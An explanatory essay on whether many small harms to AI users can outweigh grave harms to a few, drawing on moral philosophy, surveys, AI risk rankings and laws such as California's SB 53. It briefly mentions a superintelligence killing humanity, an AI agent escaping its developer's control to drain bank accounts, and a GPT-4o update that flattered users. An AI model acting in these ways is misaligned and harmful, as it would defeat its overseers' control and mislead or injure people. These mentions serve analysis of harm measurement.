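Greaves and MacAskill also mention a man in wartime Britain deciding whether to fight. His decision will make almost no difference to any other individual, yet he may be obliged to join up. Heikkinen replies that small benefits can count when nothing much weightier competes with them. This answer works well for voting, another of Greaves and MacAskill's examples, but not for the soldier, who might be killed. Heikkinen adds that full aggregationists also struggle to explain why we must contribute to a joint effort when our own contribution seems to make no difference.

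He advises longtermists to argue against limits on adding, because longtermism that respected those limits would recommend few real projects. Longtermists may well persuade people who can't accept the verdict about the volcano. But those people would then have to explain why we shouldn't let ten patients die to reduce the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in ten trillion.

### If a superintelligence killed everyone

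Torres doubts that a superintelligence will wipe us out, but asks how different views would judge one that had goals contrary to ours and killed everyone within a week. Equivalence theorists, including Torres, would condemn the suffering and the early deaths. People with a "further-loss view" would agree, but also regret losing the happiness, art and science that could have followed. Most people who think the world would be better without us would still condemn the killing. Torres calls the position these groups share the "consensus view", which holds that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death.

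Parfit and equivalence theorists disagree about how much worse it is to kill everyone than almost everyone. Parfit thought that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing all of it was far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. For an equivalence theorist, killing the last one per cent adds about 80 million deaths. Torres adds that knowing humanity was about to end could cause despair that other catastrophes don't, which is close to Finneron-Burns's point about distress.

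A strict non-aggregationist can also condemn the superintelligence's makers without adding up the deaths, because each of the eight billion victims could object to being killed. But an equivalence theorist who is as horrified by the catastrophe as any longtermist could still tell Sarah to give her $1 million to GiveDirectly, if the research would barely reduce anyone's risk.

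## Can minor harms to millions of AI users outweigh a grave harm to a few?

In the regulator's first choice, each of twenty million people lost one minute because of the chatbot's fault, and nobody lost anything more. Real cases are rarely this simple. When people complain that an AI product does a little harm to millions, they may mean that everyone loses something trivial, but they may also mean that the same person repeatedly suffers small losses, that the average loss is small although a few people suffer badly, or that the product damages something everyone shares. The objection to adding applies in full only where everyone's loss is trivial.

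### A day without ChatGPT

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT was slow or unavailable for many users for much of the day. Most of them presumably waited or did their work another way. If they suffered nothing worse, the outage was like the chatbot's fault but affected more people, and critics of adding up harms would treat it the same way.

Even an outage probably isn't trivial for everyone, though, since someone may have missed an important deadline. Harms that are sure to be trivial for every one of several million people may be quite rare, which limits how often the critics' objection applies in its pure form.

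### Two hours a week

Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford University surveyed 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but that a colleague has to fix. They reported in Harvard Business Review in September 2025 that 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and that each instance took almost two hours to deal with.

Losing two hours to workslop once is only annoying, but someone who lost two hours to it every week would lose about 100 hours a year, or 4,000 hours over a forty-year career. Critics of aggregation don't object to adding up these hours, because one person loses them all. On the invented scale used earlier, where a death scores 100 and a lost hour 0.0003, the 4,000 hours score 1.2. With a cut-off of one tenth, that is too little to count against a death but enough to count against a broken arm, which scores 6. A single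 lost hour would be too little to count against the broken arm.

Judging each small loss separately would therefore be a mistake. Wu discusses an example of Warren Quinn's in which a machine gives someone electric shocks at any level from 0 to 1,000. Moving up one level barely changes the pain and earns the person $10,000. Each step looks worth taking, but after a thousand of them the person has $10 million and is in excruciating pain. A company that weighed each small loss to a user against some small benefit could make the same mistake.

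The period we add over also matters. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) describe a Dutch method for setting health priorities that resembles limited aggregation. It measures burdens in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. If a patient loses less than a tenth of a unit per year to an illness, treating it has no claim on money that could save lives instead. But someone who lost 0.09 of a unit every year for fifty years would lose the equivalent of four and a half healthy years without ever reaching the limit. A regulator who recorded harm to AI users by the incident or by the month could overlook large losses in the same way.

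### An average over 800 million people

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. For most people this was a nuisance at worst, but it could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. That October, the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but an average across all users can obscure what happens to even this many vulnerable people.

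In the regulator's original table, a one-minute wait scored 1 and the patient's ordeal scored one million. An average harm of 1 across twenty million users could mean that each of them waits a minute, or that twenty of them suffer as badly as the patient while the rest lose nothing. The total is twenty million either way, so a full aggregationist has no reason to distinguish the two cases. Someone who accepts limited aggregation must distinguish them, because on that view twenty grave harms outweigh one grave harm, but no number of one-minute waits does.

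If nobody can tell who the twenty will be, the dispute about risk returns. Each user has a one-in-a-million chance of a harm scored at one million, so on an ex ante view each has a claim worth 1, no stronger than a claim against waiting a minute. The hidden cases could count under both the ex post view and Francis's rule. The ex ante theorist has a partial answer when the danger is visible in the conversation, as it was in the ones OpenAI counted. A company that can recognise users in danger can treat each of them as having a strong claim instead of averaging their risk with everyone else's.

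### Damage to public information

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them.

Someone who gets a wrong answer about the news may lose nothing by it. But if enough people are misinformed, it becomes harder for everyone, including people who have never used an AI assistant, to agree on what a government has done or to vote it out for doing it. The broadcasters didn't measure that kind of damage, and we would miss it if we multiplied each user's private loss by the number of users.

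No source discussed here works out how a contractualist should treat this damage, but the personal-reasons restriction allows individuals to object to it. If someone poisons a town's only reservoir, each of a thousand residents loses the whole water supply, not a thousandth of it. Similarly, each citizen has a personal interest in living where people can find out what is true, and can object to losing that without adding anyone else's loss to her own. We can then compare her claim with the patient's, and it may be strong enough to count.

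No single wrong answer from an AI assistant ruins public knowledge, so a citizen can hardly object to any one of them. She has to object instead to the general practice of releasing unreliable assistants. Some of the damage may also harm no one personally, such as an error in a historical record that no one alive will ever need. Scanlon could count that as bad, but not as a wrong done to anybody.

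### A million separate decisions

Parfit argued in 2003 that we can't ignore even losses that really are trivial for everyone, because if we always ignored them we might all be worse off.

He imagined a community of just over a million people. Each of them in turn can escape a year of pain if everyone else suffers one minute of the same pain. A critic of adding will spare the one person every time, since a minute of pain is trivial beside a year of it. With a million decisions, each person suffers about a million minutes of pain for the sake of others, which is about 694 days. Each person also escapes one year, or 525,600 minutes. Everyone therefore ends up with about 329 more days of pain than if the community had never spared anyone. (Parfit gives the net loss as a year, because his community is slightly larger and he uses round figures.)

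This is a clever argument because it never adds one person's pain to another's. It adds only within each life, which the critics allow.

However, the argument doesn't show that numbers always matter. If each decision gave one person forty more years of life and took one minute from everyone else, then after one decision for each person in a community of a million, everyone would have lost 694 days and gained forty years. Repetition would make everyone worse off only if there were more than about 21 million people, since forty years contain about 21 million minutes. That is also the number at which a full aggregationist would stop saving the one person. So if the argument succeeds, it supports full aggregation in particular, not just the view that numbers should count for something.

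We can apply it to the pump and the chatbot. If each of the twenty million users took a turn as the patient, and the regulator fixed the pump every time, each user would spend twenty million minutes waiting. That is 38 years, a very long wait to avoid several days of agony.

But Parfit assumes that the effects are equally distributed, and hospital patients are far more likely than healthy people to need a drug pump. If the agony always falls on a small group, fixing the pumps is good for that group and slightly bad for everyone else. We could then defend fixing the chatbot only by weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, which is what the critics object to.

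### Fifty doses of a painkiller

Even where everyone does take a turn, it may not follow that each decision is wrong. The blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) calls the critics' position indefensible because of this argument. A commenter who also favours adding up harms replies that it would be wrong to give someone fifty doses of a painkiller in fifty minutes, but fine to give one.

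The blogger answers that the effect of a second dose depends on whether there was a first. In Parfit's community, by contrast, sparing Bob a year of pain does as much good whether or not anyone has spared Jim. If all the decisions are alike and the series is wrong, it seems that each decision must be wrong.

The commenter grants that the consequences of the decisions are independent, but wonders whether their moral status is too. A person might reasonably reject a principle that allowed a million such decisions but have no reason to reject one that allowed a single decision. The blogger accepts that contractualists might escape in this way. He cares more about whether the many small harms are worse in total, and thinks Parfit's case shows that they can be. Someone who makes only Curran's claim about duty could agree with him and still spare the one person.

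### What if we have to justify the whole policy?

Scanlon's test suits the commenter's suggestion well because it applies to principles. A member of Parfit's community can consider everything that a principle of always sparing the one person would do to her. That principle would leave her with 329 more days of pain, so she can reject it, as can everyone else, without appealing to a group's total.

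This makes the ban on adding much weaker than it first appears. Zhang distinguishes two kinds of adding. We might add when we justify a principle, by combining different people's reasons for or against it, or the principle itself might require us to add when we decide whom to help. An individualist has to forbid only the first kind, since each person may have strong reasons of her own to want a principle under which numbers count. For example, everyone in Parfit's community would want the rule that adds up the minutes.

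The same reasoning could lead the regulator back to her original table. Suppose she faces this choice every month, and each of the twenty million users is equally likely to be the next patient. If she always fixes the pump, each user loses about a minute a month. If she always fixes the chatbot, each user has a one-in-twenty-million chance each month of a harm scored at one million, an expected harm of 0.05. In expectation, each user is then better off if she always fixes the chatbot, even though this leaves a patient in agony every month.

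Few contractualists will want to tell the patient this once they know who he is. They could avoid doing so by applying Frick's Decomposition Test, under which each step of a policy is judged separately. When the regulator makes her decision, the patient faces days of agony rather than a tiny risk, and nobody else has anything comparable at stake. But if we apply that test in Parfit's community, the person whose turn it is can always insist on being spared, and everyone ends up 329 days worse off. A critic of adding up harms must, it seems, accept either that result or a policy that sometimes sacrifices a known victim to a great many trivial interests.

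Wu contrasts two ways of choosing over time. On the Immediate Perspective, we consider only the current choice and its effects. On the Planning Perspective, we compare whole sequences of choices and follow the best. He suggests that different cases may call for different perspectives. The separateness of persons may rule out combining reasons from different decisions if each decision affects different people, but it may not if the decisions keep affecting the same people. Parfit's decisions affect the same people every time, so a critic of aggregation could plan that whole series and still help the patient in a choice that arises only once.

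Horton points out that this has a strange consequence. If we plan whole series of choices, what we ought to do today can depend on whether we will be around to make the later ones. A regulator who expected the government to close her agency next month might have to spare today's victim, while one with a secure job might have to let him suffer. Wu's reply is fair, though it won't comfort the victim who is left to suffer. Wu argues that the consequence seems absurd only if we already assume the Immediate Perspective, on which today's reasons come solely from the people today's decision affects.

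In practice, the series would rarely get far enough to make everyone worse off. At one decision a day, a million decisions would take more than 2,700 years. After the first thousand, a thousand people would have escaped a year of pain, and everyone else would have suffered less than 17 hours of it. Those thousand people would be much better off, so the argument that everyone loses would not yet apply.

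AI companies can accumulate small burdens on users much faster than regulators make decisions. If a company added a one-minute safety check for each rare danger, and an ordinary user met thirty checks a day, she would lose more than 180 hours a year. She could object to that total without appealing to the burdens on any other user. The company should therefore compare each danger with the total time all its checks take from one person rather than with the minute a single check takes.

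### What people say about lives and toenails

Both sides rely on what seems obvious in such cases, so it matters how many people share their reactions. The philosophers and students in Voorhoeve's online survey, described earlier, mostly favoured limited aggregation, but they were hardly typical of the public.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom to advise a health system director who could pay for only one of two programmes. One would cure a fatal disease, and the other would cure either paraplegia or a nail disease that caused minor discomfort. Participants first compared programmes that would each cure 100 people. Those who chose to cure the fatal disease then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to deserve equal priority, or that no number would be enough.

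To the researchers' surprise, 44 per cent of respondents did not always put the more severe condition first even when the numbers were equal. Among the rest, one-fifth (about 11 per cent of the whole sample) gave answers that fit unlimited adding, and more than half (at least 28 per cent of the whole sample) gave answers that fit limited aggregation. So unlimited adding was unpopular, but the survey doesn't show that most people hold the limited view.

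The 44 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Some may believe that everyone who is ill deserves equal access to treatment, while others may simply dislike making such choices. Luptakova and Voorhoeve report that the wording made a large difference in earlier American research by Damschroder and colleagues. In that research, 12 per cent of people refused to rank the conditions when reminded that the group they didn't choose would go untreated, compared with 43 per cent when asked which group would benefit more.

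Earlier studies also suggest that people are more reluctant to add up harms when the smaller harm is very slight. In 1996, Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser ailment to do as much good as saving ten lives. When the ailment was a cyst that occasionally caused minor pain, 40.5 per cent answered that no number would be enough, compared with 4.8 per cent when it was a growth that caused debilitating headaches. In one study of 827 Americans, Damschroder and colleagues found that 40 per cent would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million of paralysis in one foot, but only 7 per cent would when the alternative was curing paraplegia.

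These judgments could still be mistaken. Voorhoeve reviews such surveys in *Balancing small against large burdens* and proposes one explanation that would discredit the public's reluctance to add up burdens across people and another that would support it. He thinks better surveys and moral argument could help us decide between them.

### Dividing a hundred years of life

Health economists have asked the slightly different question of whether people would rather give large benefits to a few patients or smaller ones to many when the total is the same. In *Measuring the social importance of concentration or dispersion of individual health benefits*, Rodríguez-Míguez and Pinto-Prades (2002) proposed a formula that allows for either preference, depending on how much each patient gains, and tested it on students in Spain.

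In *Dispersion vs. concentration of health benefits*, Hukin and Tsuchiya (2005) repeated a modified version of the experiment with members of the public in Sheffield and analysed answers from 58 people. They described programmes that each added 100 years of life in total, from six months each for 200 patients to fifty years each for two. Participants compared these with programmes that gave ten years each to varying numbers of patients.

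| Programme | Number of patients gaining ten years each that people judged equally good |
|---|---|
| 6 months each for 200 patients | 9.1 |
| 1 year each for 100 patients | 15.5 |
| 5 years each for 20 patients | 12.9 |
| 20 years each for 5 patients | 8.3 |
| 50 years each for 2 patients | 5.5 |

People preferred to spread the years out, but not too thinly. If they had cared only about the total, every figure would be 10. Hukin and Tsuchiya fitted a curve to the answers and estimated that people preferred spreading the years when each patient gained more than about 2.6 years, and concentrating them when each gained less. The comparable threshold in the Spanish study was 9.1 years. It would be unwise to rely on either figure, because the two are so far apart and the Sheffield study was small and preliminary.

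This isn't good evidence for ignoring small benefits altogether. People still judged six months each for 200 patients to be about as good as ten years each for nine, and the smallest gain they considered was more than 260,000 minutes. Both teams also assumed that a programme's value is the sum of the values of its benefits to individuals. Their formula can give a small benefit very little weight, but never zero, so enough small benefits will always outweigh a large one. This means the method couldn't have detected a firm refusal to add up benefits across people.

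### A sum or a product?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared what they call utilitarian and contractualist ways of reaching a compromise. They asked American adults to choose the best compromise from three proposals that a hypothetical local health department was considering. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts.

In one example, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one of three groups and by $101 for each of the other two. Another would save every group $51. A utilitarian sum favours the unequal proposal, which saves $203 in total, over the equal one, which saves $153. The contractualist method, called the Nash product, multiplies the savings instead. It favours the equal proposal, with a product of 132,651 against 10,201, because one very small saving makes the whole product much smaller.

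Where the two methods disagreed, people mostly chose the product's proposal. Without charts, they chose it in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. With charts, they chose the product's in 67 to 76 per cent of answers, depending on the charts, and the sum's in 11 to 18 per cent. Random guessing would have picked each about a third of the time.

However, a Nash product differs from Scanlon's test because it does not let anyone reject a principle because of their own loss. As Moore and colleagues note, multiplying benefits is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the product still aggregates, and enough tiny benefits can outweigh a huge one. For example, raising the benefits of 464 or more people from 1 to 1.01 increases the product more than raising one person's benefit from 1 to 101. With a large enough audience, maximising the product would likewise mean leaving Jones in the transmitter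 room.

The experiment also kept the groups the same size, so it couldn't test whether numbers should matter. It is better evidence that people dislike unequal compromises. A full aggregationist can accept that dislike by giving extra weight to those who get least. People also preferred the product to a rule of helping whoever would gain least, which is somewhat closer to strict non-aggregation. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that other forms of contractualism might fit people's judgments better.

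They gave the same problems to several language models, describing the steps of each calculation in words instead of showing charts. GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But it often did badly on problems that should have been easy, where both methods recommended the same proposal. In the main set of problems, it chose that proposal more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. It did better on a second set with more varied numbers. Claude 3 performed much like GPT-4, and smaller models did worse.

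The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so its results provide little evidence about the systems people use now. No model had to choose between one person's agony and a minute's delay for millions, so a model could favor the Nash product every time and still recommend fixing the chatbot before the pump.

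## Where do AI risk rankings and laws add harms, and what would change if they did not?

The regulator's staff multiplied a severity score by the number of people harmed. People who compile real rankings of AI risks rarely do this openly. They ask experts how severe a harm would be, but their idea of severity often already includes the number of victims.

### A death, or a cent from each of 100 million people

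For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. For a given risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was to occur between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. MIT FutureTech has published the question wording.

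The definitions of the levels largely account for the number of people harmed, even though the question doesn't ask anyone to multiply by it. The full scale covers ten areas of harm, including damage to democracy and the environment, but three are enough to show this.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
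| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

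The dollar figures are totals, with no minimum loss per person. If 100 million people lose a cent each, the total is $1 million, enough to reach the same level as a death. If everyone alive loses $12.50, the total is $100 billion, the same level as more than a million deaths.

The scale would also rank the regulator's chatbot above the drug pump. The patient suffers terribly but survives, so his ordeal counts as "minor". The twenty million users lose about 333,000 hours in total. If we treat that time as a financial loss at $10 an hour, it comes to about $3.3 million, which counts as "substantial".

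One expert's comment shows how this could happen. The expert thought that when AI systems work less well for some groups than for others, companies' losses from the resulting bad decisions could easily exceed $100 million across the world economy. The same expert described a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, making them less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The companies' losses would count as "severe", while the patients' deaths would be one level lower if there were fewer than 100 over the five years. A critic of adding up harms would first ask how much any one person lost as a result of the companies' losses.

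Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties, asking how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression and accepting that harms on the same level may not be equally bad. In a trial of the survey, a financial loss counted as catastrophic at $10 billion. They raised the threshold to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but a loss of $50 billion then fell between two levels. The shorter scale Thompson presents in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* closes the gap by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

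### When a catastrophe is only five times as bad as nothing

The Delphi ranking does not fully aggregate harms, though. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the researchers turn an expert's answer into a single figure by multiplying the number of each severity level by its probability and adding the results. An answer of 20 per cent negligible, 30 per cent minor, 30 per cent substantial, 15 per cent severe and 5 per cent catastrophic gives an expected severity of 2.55.

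Under this method, a guaranteed catastrophe scores only five times as much as a guaranteed negligible harm. A risk with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise negligible effects, scores 1.4. A risk that is certain to injure a few people without killing anyone scores 2. The first risk therefore ranks below the second, even if the catastrophe would kill a million people and the first risk thus causes 100,000 deaths on average. A full aggregationist will find that as hard to accept as a contractualist finds the pooling of small financial losses. The scale also doesn't distinguish between one death and 99, or between two million deaths and eight billion.

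The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and false or misleading information a 12.8 per cent chance. Yet the two risks have nearly the same average severity, 3.49 and 3.44, because the experts expected false information to do a lot of moderately serious harm. Someone who added up deaths would care mostly about the difference in the chance of catastrophe.

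Even that difference is hard to interpret, because "catastrophe" need not mean deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on the harm that was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. Their finding that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe therefore can't be read as the chance of a million people dying. A critic of adding would treat a million deaths very differently from a loss of $12.50 per person, and the published figures don't separate them.

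The same study also ranked the risks without using the scale. Every expert saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Relying too much on AI, or using it unsafely, came eighth in this ranking but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have picked risks that came easily to mind, or may have cared about things the scale missed. Some may have been thinking about what dependence on a chatbot can do to a single person, but the study doesn't test that.

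### Rating one incident at a time

Other researchers rate harms that have already happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each case in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, again on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Because it rates incidents individually, it doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

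How far small harms add up then depends on what counts as one incident. If an outage delays twenty million people by a minute each, someone rating the incident can consider all those minutes together. If separate glitches delay the same people by a minute each, there are twenty million negligible incidents, and probably nobody reports any of them. Neither side of the philosophical debate thinks this difference should matter, since a full aggregationist would add up the minutes in both cases and a critic would refuse to in either.

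Hoffmann gives an example in which the total harm doesn't show how much each person loses. Several online marketplaces have been accused of rigging search results to favour their own products. She points out that even minor manipulation can do significant harm overall because the marketplaces reach so many customers. But a rival seller who goes bankrupt has a much stronger complaint than one who loses a few sales. We would need to know how the loss is distributed to say whether it should take priority over a grave harm to somebody else.

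Both severity scales rest partly on the framework in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which lists severity and spread among the things its designers planned to add later. If people who rated incidents recorded the two separately, a full aggregationist could combine them and a critic of aggregation could look at severity alone.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank harms by severity instead of scoring them numerically. They think numerical scores are often arbitrary, since people who read the same incident report disagree about how to score it. They then use a version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to see whether incidents of each type cluster at a few levels of severity. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated.

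An ordering like this is enough to compare two claims in simple cases. We can know that the patient at the pump has a stronger claim than a chatbot user without knowing how many times stronger it is, but we would need to know that to add claims together. Vei and colleagues also measure concentration across levels of severity, not across people, so we can't tell from a high figure whether a few victims bear most of the harm.

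### Fifty-one people or a billion dollars

Lawmakers have used totals too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by the size of the harm. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". Later amendments brought the New York law closer to California's.

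Ten-dollar losses to 100 million people total exactly $1 billion. That meets the threshold in New York's 2025 text, which is "at least" $1 billion, but not the one in California's, which is "more than" $1 billion. Neither text requires anyone to lose a minimum amount. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and took $11 from each of 100 million bank accounts in one operation, the $1.1 billion loss would probably count as a catastrophe in California.

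But the total isn't enough by itself. Under California's definition, the model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

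A shopping assistant that overcharged 100 million customers by $11 through an honest error would do the same financial damage but probably meet none of these conditions. The law adds up small losses only when they result from a kind of event that legislators worried about for other reasons.

Dividing the money in these thresholds by the number of people gives the financial loss that corresponds to each victim, though the people who set the thresholds may not have intended this comparison.

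| Where the threshold appears | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| A question on the forecasting site Metaculus | 1,000 killed | $200 billion | $200 million |

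The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest. The Delphi researchers set two thresholds, which means only that meeting either is enough, not that they value a life at $100,000. But the spread suggests that nobody chose the figures by asking how large a financial loss would be as bad as a death. A full aggregationist has to answer that question, and a critic of adding up harms will say it has no answer when the loss is spread across people who each lose very little.

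The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of several outcomes, including a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, so one victim is enough. Serious harm to property also counts, but the definition doesn't say whether many small losses can add up to a serious one. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" also considers scale. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU's market because of their reach, or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale". OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) also grades harms by severity, with separate draft definitions for an incident, a serious incident and a disaster.

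Critics of adding need not object to all of this. They would object if California's regulators used the definition to decide whom to help first, since 100 million people who had each lost $11 might then come before one patient in agony. But the definition mainly determines which dangers large developers must plan for. Ordinary criminal and civil laws already deal with many single deaths, and a legislature can reasonably write special rules for events that would overwhelm those laws. California also requires developers to report some incidents that injure only one person, such as when a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt.

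A contractualist could even defend the numerical threshold. Every resident has reason to want the state to prepare for large disasters, and nobody has much reason to reject a principle that requires developers to publish their plans. This defence doesn't add up harms across people, although the resulting rule depends on the number of victims.

### Four hazards in order

To see how much depends on the method, imagine that the regulator has to rank four hazards.

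- **A.** Ten named people will die.
- **B.** 100 million users each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death.
- **C.** 500 million users will each lose an hour.
- **D.** All eight billion people face a one-in-ten-million risk of dying together.

These figures are invented, and no author discussed here ranks these four cases. Suppose everyone has 40 years (about 350,000 hours) left to live, and losing an hour to hazard C is as bad as dying an hour sooner.

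| Hazard | Expected loss per person | Chance that somebody dies | Total expected loss, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 years | Certain | 10 |
| B | 21 minutes | Almost certain | 100 |
| C | 1 hour | None | About 1,430 |
| D | 2 minutes | 1 in 10 million | 800 |

The rules from earlier sections then give the following orders, with the cut-off for limited aggregation still at one tenth.

| View | Order of priority |
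|---|---|
| Full aggregation | C, D, B, A |
| Non-aggregation, ex ante | A, C, B, D |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | A, C, D, B |
| Non-aggregation, ex post, discounting first | A and B level, then C, then D |
| Francis's rule, two hazards at a time | A over C, C over D, D over A |

Full aggregation ranks by the last column of the first table. C comes first only because so many people lose an hour. If there were fewer than about 280 million of them, or if each lost less than 34 minutes, D would rank above C. D would also come first by a huge margin if we counted future people. With an expected 100 trillion of them, as in the longtermists' lower estimate, a one-in-ten-million risk of extinction would mean ten million more lives lost on average.

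Ex ante non-aggregation ranks harms by the expected loss per person, so C would still rank above B and D even if only one user lost an hour. This is perhaps the ranking's least attractive feature, since B will kill about 100 people and C will kill nobody. C ranks above B because the expected loss per user is an hour in C and 21 minutes in B, so B would overtake C if each user's risk of death rose from one in a million to three in a million.

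Limited aggregation also puts A first on the ex ante view, because no other claim is close to a tenth as strong as a claim against certain death. It puts D above B because each person's expected loss from D is exactly a tenth of the expected loss from B, which is just enough to count. If D's risk were slightly smaller, its eight billion claims would no longer count against B and the two hazards would change places, so the rank of human extinction depends on an uncomfortably small difference.

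On the ex post view that discounts for improbability first, A and B rank equally because someone is practically certain to die in either case. Anyone who accepts Scanlon's argument for saving the larger group would then rank B first. If B affected one million users instead of 100 million, the chance that anyone died would be 63 per cent, and B would rank below A. D ranks last because, as in Steuwer's Gas, almost certainly nobody will die.

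Francis's rule ranks A, C and D in a circle. A comes before C because losing an hour is too slight to count against a certain death. C comes before D, by about 1,430 lives to 800, because each person's expected loss from D is only about two minutes, which is too little to stop the lost hours from counting. But everyone exposed to D might die, so their claims count against A, and D comes before A by 800 lives to 10. B also comes before A, but after C and D.

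The circle disappears if the regulator considers all four hazards at once. The harms to the ten people in A then rule out counting the lost hours, and D has the largest remaining total. If she deals with D and starts again with the other three, she gets the order D, B, A, C. But she would have dealt with C before D if those had been the only two hazards. A ranking based on comparing two hazards at a time could therefore mislead her even if every comparison were correct.

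The Delphi method would give yet another order, C, B, A, D, which none of the philosophers' views gives. Ten certain deaths are "substantial", so A scores 3. B is about equally likely to kill fewer than 100 people or at least 100, so it scores about 3.5. If an hour is worth $10, C costs $5 billion, which is "severe" and scores 4. D is almost certain to do nothing and scores barely more than 1. People on both sides of the debate would have reason to object to this ranking.

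### What the experts would have to be asked

Most of the disagreement over these hazards is about how to use the information in the description, not about the information itself, so researchers could collect it in a form that both sides could use. They would have to ask four separate questions about each hazard.

1. What is the worst loss that any one person would suffer?
2. How likely is each person to suffer it, and how much higher is the risk for those most exposed?
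3. How many people are exposed?
4. Would the harm strike them separately or all together?

With these answers, a full aggregationist can multiply the loss, the probability and the number of people. An ex ante non-aggregationist can multiply the loss by the probability for the person most exposed and ignore the number of people. Someone with an ex post view also needs to know whether people would be harmed together. Applying Francis's rule requires knowing the worst loss as well as the expected one. If losses differ, or some people suffer both smaller and more serious ones, the researchers would have to repeat the questions for each group.

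The Delphi study already records some of this. Experts gave a probability for each level, so their answers distinguish a certain loss of 100,000 lives from a 10 per cent chance of losing a million, at least until the researchers average them. The answers don't show how the risk is divided between people. If hazard B affected only ten million users, it would kill about ten people, and an expert would give it the same answer as A, with nearly all 100 points on "substantial". But on the ex ante view, each person in A has a claim a million times as strong as any user's in B.

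Saeri and colleagues asked experts who is vulnerable to each risk, and the experts considered AI users and members of the public the most vulnerable. But the experts rated whole categories on a scale from 1 to 5, so the ratings don't show how much any one person stands to lose. A rating of 5 for AI users could mean that all of them face a moderate loss or that some of them face a terrible one.

The four questions would be harder to answer than those in the present survey, though asking them might not take much longer, since the survey already requires five numbers for each risk in each of two scenarios. The category of weapons and cyberattacks covers both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools, and nobody can give one figure for the worst loss or the probability per person across that whole range. Experts would need narrower scenarios, which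 Saeri and colleagues avoided because they would have lengthened an already long survey.

Better questions also wouldn't remove disagreement about the facts. The experts differed most over how likely catastrophe is, particularly where there is no history to go on. According to the study, domain experts often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

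### Do the two camps disagree about adding?

People who work on AI's effects on society often focus mainly on either present harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy, or the risk that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. The two groups may seem to disagree because those concerned with extinction multiply by enormous numbers and the others refuse to.

A position paper from the non-profit group AlgorithmWatch provides some evidence for this. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to calculations that "multiply across infinite future generations", because even a 1 per cent chance of affecting so many people will outweigh anything that affects only the present, including human rights violations. They add that moral worth, in Kant's sense, isn't a quantity that can grow large enough to outweigh our duties to people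 today. A critic of aggregation could agree with all of these points.

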